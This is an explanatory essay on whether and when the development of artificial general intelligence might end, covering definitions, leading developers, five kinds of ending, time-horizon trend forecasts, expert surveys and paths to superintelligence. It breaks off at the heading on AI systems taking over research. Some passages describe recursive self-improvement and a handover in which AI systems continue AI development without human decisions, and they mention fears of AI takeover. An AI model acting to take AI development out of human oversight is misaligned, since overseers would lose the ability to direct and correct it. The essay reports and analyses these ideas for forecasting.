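# Whether and when the development of artificial general intelligence will end, and why this is hard to forecast

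## What AGI development is and what would count as its end

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Most AI has been much narrower. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, for example, could do almost nothing else. The founders of AI research in the 1950s wanted a general system, but most of their successors set the aim aside as too hard. Since about 2010 a few companies have taken it up again with far more money, and as of late 2026 some of the world's richest companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. It is hard to forecast whether and when that effort will end, partly because people disagree about what the effort is and what would count as its end.

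Definitions of AGI differ mainly in how much they require of a system, and the choice of definition can change a forecast by years. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, require only that a system can reason across a wide range of domains, even if it isn't especially good at anything. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, requires autonomy, generality and intelligence together, each at or above the level of the most capable people. AGI already exists by the loosest definitions. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said early in 2026 that "we've achieved AGI", after accepting a podcaster's definition under which a system only has to build a company worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that few AI researchers accept that definition and that they do not agree on a better one.

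Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and refers to an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. People usually guess that it would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps so that the network scores better at some task. For the models behind chatbots, the first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the network learns from a very large body of data, mostly by predicting what comes next in a text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions, work through problems and use software. All of this takes compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres. More compute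 has so far produced more capable models, which is why developers spend so much on it. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, a status it usually loses within about a year.

### Who is trying to build it

A handful of companies build the most powerful AI systems, according to *Leading AI companies*, a tracker run by the research institute Epoch AI. Of these, OpenAI states its aim most plainly. In a June 2026 policy agenda, it described its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity (OpenAI, 2026). On its home page, the company says it expects its research to eventually lead to AGI, which it describes as "a system that can solve human-level problems".

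Google DeepMind was interested in AGI before Google bought it. *Who's Involved?*, by Aguirre, reports that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said the terms of the sale provided for research into general AI. According to Aguirre, the founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, also set out specifically to develop AGI. Meta adopted the goal later, and as of March 2025 it planned to develop AGI and release it openly.

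Anthropic is harder to classify. Aguirre counts it among the companies founded to build AGI, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term and prefers "powerful AI". Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) quotes the company's formal purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced A.I."

The main Chinese developers at the frontier are Alibaba and DeepSeek, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places in the top tier alongside Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that the company's goal was AGI, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the same of his company in interviews. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues had already listed two other Chinese groups, Baidu Research and Tencent AI Lab, as AGI projects.

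Companies are spending very large sums on AI, though nobody publishes a budget for AGI itself. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The first four alone expect to spend over $720 billion, about three times what they spent two years ago, and most of it goes to AI, according to New York Times figures cited in International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. But the companies also use the same data centres to serve advertisements and rent computing power to banks. Anthropic had to disclose more detailed figures in order to sell shares. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which only $2.4 billion went on serving paying customers, according to *Anthropic IPO puts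 mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026). The other $6.5 billion is a rough upper limit on what the company spent on compute for better models. It has committed to spending another $900.9 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer.

### Where the effort begins and stops

In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues tried to count the world's AGI projects for a think tank, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Their figures are now out of date, but AGI projects are still hard to count. The researchers worked from published material: the field's own journal and conference proceedings, web searches, the business database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub, and tips from readers of an earlier survey. They counted a project as active if it had shown any visible activity in the previous three years,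 even if it had since disbanded. They found 72 projects in 37 countries. About half were in private companies, and the largest had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. OpenAI and DeepMind were two of the four largest, and the other two were academic brain-research projects in Lausanne.

The earlier survey had found 45 projects in 2017, but a repeat search for that year using the later survey's better methods found 70. Nearly all of the apparent growth to 72 therefore came from more thorough searching. The later survey treats even 72 as a lower bound, because its searches were mainly in English and could not detect secret work.

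Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects that did only deep learning unless those projects explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is the technique behind every frontier model today. They excluded these projects because there were far too many to go through one by one, and they would have swamped everything else. Their count therefore depends, for the most important technique, on what people said about their work.

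A team that finds a cheaper way to train language models advances general capability whether or not anyone on the team cares about AGI. Most AI researchers work on specific problems in areas such as speech recognition, robotics, or chip design, and would continue if every group with a declared AGI goal closed. Some of their work would still bring AGI closer. Fitzgerald and colleagues aptly borrow the phrase "fuzzy set" to describe the AGI community.

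AGI development is better defined as work whose stated aim or foreseeable result is AGI. A test based on the stated aim alone would miss a company that trains increasingly general models but calls them products. However, what counts as foreseeable is a matter of judgement. Someone who thinks today's methods can never lead to AGI will count less work as AGI development than someone who thinks those methods have almost achieved it.

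### Five kinds of ending

*60+ Possible Futures*, a list compiled on an internet forum, originally had 22 futures in which nobody ever builds AGI. Some are close to jokes, such as one in which aliens melt all the computers. In the serious ones, development ends in one of three ways: people abandon the work, governments forbid it, or it becomes physically impossible. If the work goes well, at least on its own terms, development could end in two other ways, with developers either reaching AGI or handing the job over to AI systems.

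Reaching AGI is the ending that the developers have in mind. It would end the effort by achieving its goal, but the developers may then pursue a more ambitious one, and OpenAI already seems to be looking for one. Its November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, is about superintelligence and how far to let it exceed people. Whether anyone would stop working after AGI is therefore a separate question from whether AGI arrives.

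People could abandon the work because progress stalls, because the money runs out, or because they decide they don't want the result. *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, includes a scenario that combines the first two. Developers run short of good training data, larger models stop repaying their cost, and investors leave. Start-ups with grand ambitions fold or become consultancies. Yet tens of millions of people keep using AI assistants, and engineers keep making the models smaller and cheaper. The scenario's dates have proved inaccurate (its investment drought falls in 2026, the year of the $828 billion), but it is still a useful picture of what abandonment might look like, because so much of the industry survives.

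A prohibition requires governments to act, though they might not have AGI in mind. Aguirre proposes a deliberate one, with hard legal caps on the compute that anyone may use to train or run a model and security features in the chips to help enforce them. *60+ Possible Futures* describes a less deliberate version, in which rules against discrimination and job losses make AI research so unprofitable that companies give it up.

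Physical impossibility covers two situations. In the first, people lose the means to continue because a war or some other disaster destroys the chip factories, the knowledge of how to build them, or the people themselves. Development would then stop at once, for as long as the loss lasted. In the second, AGI was never possible, or would take more energy and materials than anyone could ever supply. Development could continue anyway, just as alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold by methods that could not work. People would stop because of the impossibility only if they discovered it or got tired of failing, and either would count as abandonment.

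One possible ending is a handover, in which AI systems take over the work of building AI and people stop doing it. Part of this is under way. Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's own code in September 2026, according to the share prospectus summarised in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry, reads the prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and takes its core business plan to be "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. The share of code is a weak guide to how close the handover is, since people still have to decide what to build and whether it worked. If they handed over those decisions too, AI systems would continue the work without them, probably faster.

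These kinds of ending can also overlap. In one entry in *60+ Possible Futures*, people build an AGI that does nothing for centuries except prevent them from building another, so development ends through both success and prohibition.

### Pause or end, one place or everywhere, goal or activity

A pause is a halt that people intend to lift or later do lift. A permanent end is a halt after which nobody ever resumes the work. The two can look identical at first. OpenAI's halt was clearly a pause, because it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a time in September 2026 and by November was calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei's call the same month for the industry to slow down was not a call for a pause, because work would continue. Aguirre's proposal is harder to classify, because he would keep AGI off limits until people have the science and institutions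 to build it safely, which might take ten years or might never happen.

Whether a halt to AGI development is permanent depends on what people do later, whatever they intended at the start. A later government may repeal a ban that was meant to last forever, and a temporary pause becomes permanent if nobody ever lifts it. So no one can confirm a permanent end while anyone is left who could start again. Forecasters can only ask about a halt of a fixed length, such as ten years without a new frontier model anywhere.

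The word "anywhere" makes this condition hard to meet. According to Stanford HAI's report, the four leading American developers were within 22 points of each other in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On the usual reading of such scores, voters prefer a model with a 22-point lead about 53% of the time. If any one of the four had shut down that month, the frontier would hardly have moved. If the United States had stopped all four, Alibaba would have led, 54 points below Anthropic's earlier score. With a gap that size, voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 58% of the time. Votes on answers measure only part of what a model can do, so the real gap may have been wider, but a halt by one company or one country would still have left capable developers at work elsewhere.

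Researchers can also abandon the goal of AGI while continuing AI research, and this has nearly happened once. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction he still updates, recalls that AI began with human-comparable intelligence as its ultimate goal and that the early projects aimed at it all failed. Most of the field turned to narrower problems, and some of the AI research that continued, particularly on neural networks, later made the original goal look attainable again.

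If every company named above stopped using the word AGI but kept training larger models as before, AGI development at those companies would end under the rule Fitzgerald and colleagues used for deep learning, which counts a project only if it says it is trying to build AGI. It would continue under the definition that includes foreseeable results. This change in wording has already partly happened: Anthropic's formal purpose does not mention AGI, and neither does OpenAI's November statement. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found many projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so, enough that they had to list them separately. A forecast that AGI development will be over by 2040 could therefore come true through a change of vocabulary, unless the forecaster specifies what has to stop. One option is training runs above a stated amount of compute, which companies could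 not end by describing their work differently.

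## When AGI might be reached

Published dates for AGI run from 2027 to well into the next century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving and about what counts as AGI. Most forecasters extend a trend, survey experts, pool many people's estimates on a forecasting website, or model what happens once AI systems do AI research. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the American research organisation RAND. Language models did most of the drafting, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review found that dates had moved earlier under several independent methods, but that nobody can say how well calibrated the methods are because the field has no resolved forecasts to check them against.

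### Extending a trend

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models tend to succeed at the short ones and fail at the long ones, so METR fits a curve for the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, and METR chooses a and b to match the model's results. The curve crosses 50% where log t = a/b, and that value of t is the model's time horizon.

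METR staff, among them Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), introduced the measure in March 2025. The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. On the new tasks, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon to be at least 16 hours, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts at the upper end of what the tasks could measure.

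If the doubling continues, a model with a one-year horizon should arrive about seven doublings after March 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times 16 hours, and seven doublings give a 128-fold increase.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's results with much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026, citing The Information). Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would reach a working year, which is 50 times as long, after about 5.6 doublings.

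| Doubling time | From 16 hours in March 2026 | From 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's January rate since 2024) | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| 3.6 months (the November rate) | April 2028 | May 2028 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | July 2028 |
| 196 days (the rate since 2019) | December 2029 | September 2029 |

The two starting points agree well, but their agreement makes the method look more reliable than it is. METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in the spring, so the first column starts at the edge of the measurable range. The second column uses a press account of a result that depends partly on estimates of how long the tasks take people, because few people will spend weeks on a test task.

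The starting value could be far from the true one. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress at recent rates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reruns the analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would move the forecast dates by about five months.

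METR's fast doubling time since 2024 may partly reflect how task difficulty varies with length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By Metavert's figures, the time horizon of leading models rose from about 4 minutes to between 15 and 30 minutes during 2024, so METR's fast trend begins in this easier range. This can't be the whole explanation, because the horizon has kept doubling nearly as fast since passing 30 minutes.

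The trend has also not produced false alarms so far. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours within weeks, and if The Information is right about Astra, the year will end near the top of her range.

### What a one-year horizon would leave out

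A model with a one-year time horizon would not necessarily be AGI. It would succeed half the time at long tasks of the kind METR uses, and a computer can check the answers to most of those. Developers train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that pass the check, so these skills are likely to improve fastest. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of an earlier version of the chart, found only 14 tasks in the range of task lengths that then separated the leading models. Most were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which OpenAI had explicitly targeted in training.

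In its November update, METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Real work also seems to be harder than test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore probably under four hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. If that gap stayed the same size, the dates in the table would be a little over a year later. Naam's *The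 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap is growing. It finds that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest.

OpenAI's figures still show fast improvement. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the length they could handle at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. These figures have a flaw that METR's don't, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may have changed their choices as the models improved. But they come closer to measuring what AI can do in an office, and they suggest that METR's chart overstates it.

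### Asking experts and crowds

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing a trend by asking people who know the field to weigh all the evidence together. The largest, by the research group AI Impacts, asked thousands of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. The group's survey a year earlier had given 2060.

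Respondents also gave dates for the full automation of labour, with a median of 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap between the two medians partly by the time it takes an economy to adopt machines. But respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases. A machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, so the answers are hard to reconcile. Asking the question differently can move the median by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition. Many respondents probably have no settled view on dates so far ahead. The answers are also old. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, called this the most recent large survey, but AI Impacts collected the responses in 2023, when the best models had horizons of a few minutes.

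A newer source is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events). LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

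Those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate of the chance that it will was 80%, counting AGI as having arrived if most of the panel would agree that it exists. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, though medians from different people don't combine exactly. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel look more confident of AGI than it was.

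The panel answered before most of the year's striking results, and it would probably give earlier dates now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts of several groups, and his own, with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. This counts against discounting executives' forecasts because they have something to sell. But the comparison covers only 18 months and fairly well-defined skills, and someone who was right about coding in 2026 could still be wrong about AGI.

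Executives have also revised their forecasts quickly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he said two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to get governments to take the technology more seriously. His co-founder, Shane Legg, has raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reports. The change came amid a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, many of which nobody has yet checked independently.

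Forecasting platforms, of which Metaculus is the main one for AGI, let anyone give a probability or a date, combine the answers, and score people once the outcome is known. A July 2026 copy of Metaculus's question list gave August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" one, each based on about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters. Users can revise their answers at any time, so their dates reflect recent news better than a survey's do. Scoring rewards accuracy, at least on questions that close soon, but there has been no AGI outcome to score. The forecasters are also volunteers with an interest in the subject. Sarma and colleagues note that the platform's estimates went from about 50 years away to about five over several years. If the later estimate is about right, the same method earlier produced one that was badly wrong.

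### Modelling automated AI research

A plain trend line leaves out recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has built a model that includes it, with AI systems taking over more of the coding and then more of the research. How much AI development accelerates depends on how much human labour these systems replace and how much other factors, such as the compute available for experiments, limit progress.

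An early milestone in the model is the "automated coder", an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. To forecast when it would arrive, the group originally chose a METR time horizon that such a system would need and estimated when models would reach it. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That judgement alone reduced the number of doublings in time horizon still needed by about one and a half.

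By August the group preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, instead of time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out that no one knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, because an uplift of one means no help. On that assumption, going from an uplift of 1.5 to 3 takes two doublings, since uplift minus one rises from 0.5 to 1 and then to 2.

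Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. They also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, though they had little confidence in this last point.

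Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed their forecasts within a week. They took the report to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a chance of under 4% that progress would speed up that much by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work. They define it roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

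Their case for 2027 does not depend entirely on runaway feedback. One of their simpler methods assumes that progress continues at its recent pace and gives July or September 2027. Another extrapolates Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI and gives late 2027. The full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, comes from extrapolating what employees say about their own speed.

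But these methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most useful, and METR would not have been surprised by any true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. METR also cautioned that the benchmark index uses easily checked tasks and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The finding depends heavily on models that the public cannot use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump in scores, with Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace.

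OpenAI's data show a much smaller change. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of a similar index, compared with 14 a year in Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier since late 2024. That is 17% faster, far short of double. This may be because Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI in using AI for research, or because the two companies' indexes aren't comparable, but outsiders can't currently tell which.

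Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's measured progress only doubled. METR treated this estimate as very weak evidence because employees gave it in casual polls. Even if the estimate were right, the company would not speed up as much as its staff, because experiments still take as long to run and each chip can run only one at a time.

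The hardest thing to extrapolate is research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. In the median run of the restricted AI Futures model, AI systems already matched a typical human researcher at this in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's tests of AI-designed evaluations, published ten days after the forecast, and with OpenAI's interviews with its own researchers, who credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models. One researcher still thought he was better than AI at picking ideas but was not at all sure that would last. If taste lags the other skills by a couple of years, forecasts that assume it has kept up will be too early by about as much.

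Not everyone who follows AI closely has accepted 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. The evidence makes 2027 a serious possibility, but a group whose model failed so badly over three months does not have good reason to be confident about the following twelve months.

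### How the definition moves the date

The superhuman AI researcher in the AI Futures forecasts would not necessarily be AGI, because it only has to be able to do AI research and could be useless at law or accounting. The forecasters do expect it to lead to more general systems soon afterwards.

Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to meet four criteria. It must pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and score 90% on a test of interpreting pronouns whose meaning depends on background knowledge. It must also do better than three-quarters of candidates on the mathematics part of an American university entrance test, which models have long been able to do, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen in under 100 hours of play. A system could meet all four criteria and still be of no use to employers.

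The question on "general" AI requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score highly on examination questions and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. The date therefore depends partly on robotics, because a system that could do every desk job but could not assemble the car would not qualify.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI does not require a robot, but it sets a much higher standard for cognitive ability. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a system must outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

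| Forecast | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes four modest tests | August 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder tests, plus building a model car | October 2032 |
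| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that beat people at every task | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Top-tenth performance at most non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Forecasts differ partly because definitions of AGI differ, but forecasters also disagree about how soon AI will reach a given capability. AI that can automate all white-collar work is at least as demanding as the institute's version of AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, a date over twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts' median. More generally, Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation often come to very different conclusions.

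Some forecasts seem to disagree only because they are about different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably affects society. Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the last. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. AGI development achieves its goal when the capability first exists, which may happen inside a company months before anyone else knows.

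Even if AGI is reached, the dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests that people might not agree that it has been. The ARC-AGI-3 test is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them, but in March 2026 the best AI models scored below 1%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays.

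OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. Someone who takes the higher score as a sign of AGI can argue that the test was meant to measure the ability to learn new skills quickly, which earlier models lacked. They can also argue that memory tools are a legitimate part of an AI system, much as a notebook is part of how a person works, and that the standard set-up handicaps Astra by removing these tools.

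The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Sceptics can add that the extra 37 points came from changing the set-up, not the model, and that a system that plays unfamiliar games very well may still be poor at most jobs. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI claims, also disputed that Astra is AGI. OpenAI's own records support the sceptics here. Its agents, by then using some of the best models available, completed only a quarter of their attempts at writing code that serves models to users, a common kind of programming. Astra's higher score is good evidence that AI can now learn some new tasks quickly, which matters for the forecasts, but it falls well short of showing that Astra can do most intellectual work.

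Other proposed tests would give other answers. One group, whose work Sarma and colleagues describe, adapted the tests psychologists use for human intelligence and scored GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Hassabis proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Almost every human would fail this test. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ends its latest list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Lee points out that the report grades its own predictions each year and asks how it will grade this one.

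## Whether the work would stop once AGI is reached

The dates in the previous section would mark the end of AGI development only if developers stopped once they had AGI, and they would have little commercial reason to. Their competitors would be close behind, they would still have data centres to pay for, and a better model would still attract more customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons, which would still apply after AGI, are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible.

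The first developer to reach AGI might still stop the others from continuing. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, lists four ways a race to AGI can end: an agreement or an outside force stops it, one side wins and then stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them carry on to superintelligence at about the same speed. Aguirre doubts that anyone could win peacefully, because a government that saw a rival close to such power would have strong reasons to sabotage or attack the project first. Even if a winner met no opposition and stopped its rivals, it might well continue its own work.

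### Going on to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, examines how AI could get from human level to superintelligence and what might prevent it. In the paper, a system counts as AGI if it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligence, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must be about ten times faster.

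AI will probably not level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count the combined intelligence of groups of AI systems. Anyone with enough chips can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, which is impossible with a person. Developers can also run the copies faster than human thought and pass what one copy learns to the others. These advantages all grow with compute. If progress stalls, it is therefore more likely to stall below human level or well above it.

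Genewein and colleagues estimate the future growth of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by multiplying three yearly growth rates. Each year, better chips give about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on chips grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same compute. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, so for every AI system running today, developers could run more copies than there are people.

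Spending can't grow 2.5 times a year for the full ten years, because it would exceed the output of the world economy in about six. But much of the argument holds without that growth. The paper also considers improvements in chips and algorithms alone, which would cut the compute cost of a fixed job at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

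Developers could turn this compute into superintelligence by training larger models, finding a different method, organising many AGI systems into groups, or having AI improve AI, and they could combine these routes. Groups would be the hardest route to prevent, because they might need no new invention. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, and find it hard to argue that this would not be superintelligence. It is less clear that such a group would work in practice, because human organisations benefit from members who know different things, and nobody yet knows how much a million copies of one model can add to each other's thinking.

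Genewein and colleagues do not put a probability on any of this. They think current methods may equally reach their limits by the end of the decade, and they list seven possible bottlenecks without claiming to know which will matter. Two of these apply especially to progress beyond human level. Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed, so they may be poor at forming new ones. Developers also need to be able to tell whether a system is improving, which is harder once it outperforms the people who evaluate its work.

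Scott Alexander gives probabilities in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and estimates how long several milestones would take after AGI.

| Milestone after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI that could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
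| AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no estimate |

Alexander's main argument for a short gap is that AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level in many fields within a few years, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. Chess and Go programs needed only a few years to get from beating some professionals to beating everyone. But a chess program can learn from games against itself, and the winner is always clear. In most fields the training data comes from people and runs out near the top of the human range, which is one of Alexander's arguments for a longer gap.

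These figures are one writer's judgement, and the ranges are wide. He sees a one-in-four chance that the second milestone takes more than 50 years, which would give people plenty of time to change their minds. In his median case, though, AI surpasses human geniuses about six years before human-level AI has taken over half of office work. Governments and voters would then have to decide whether to go further without having seen most of AGI's effects on the economy.

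### AI systems take over the research

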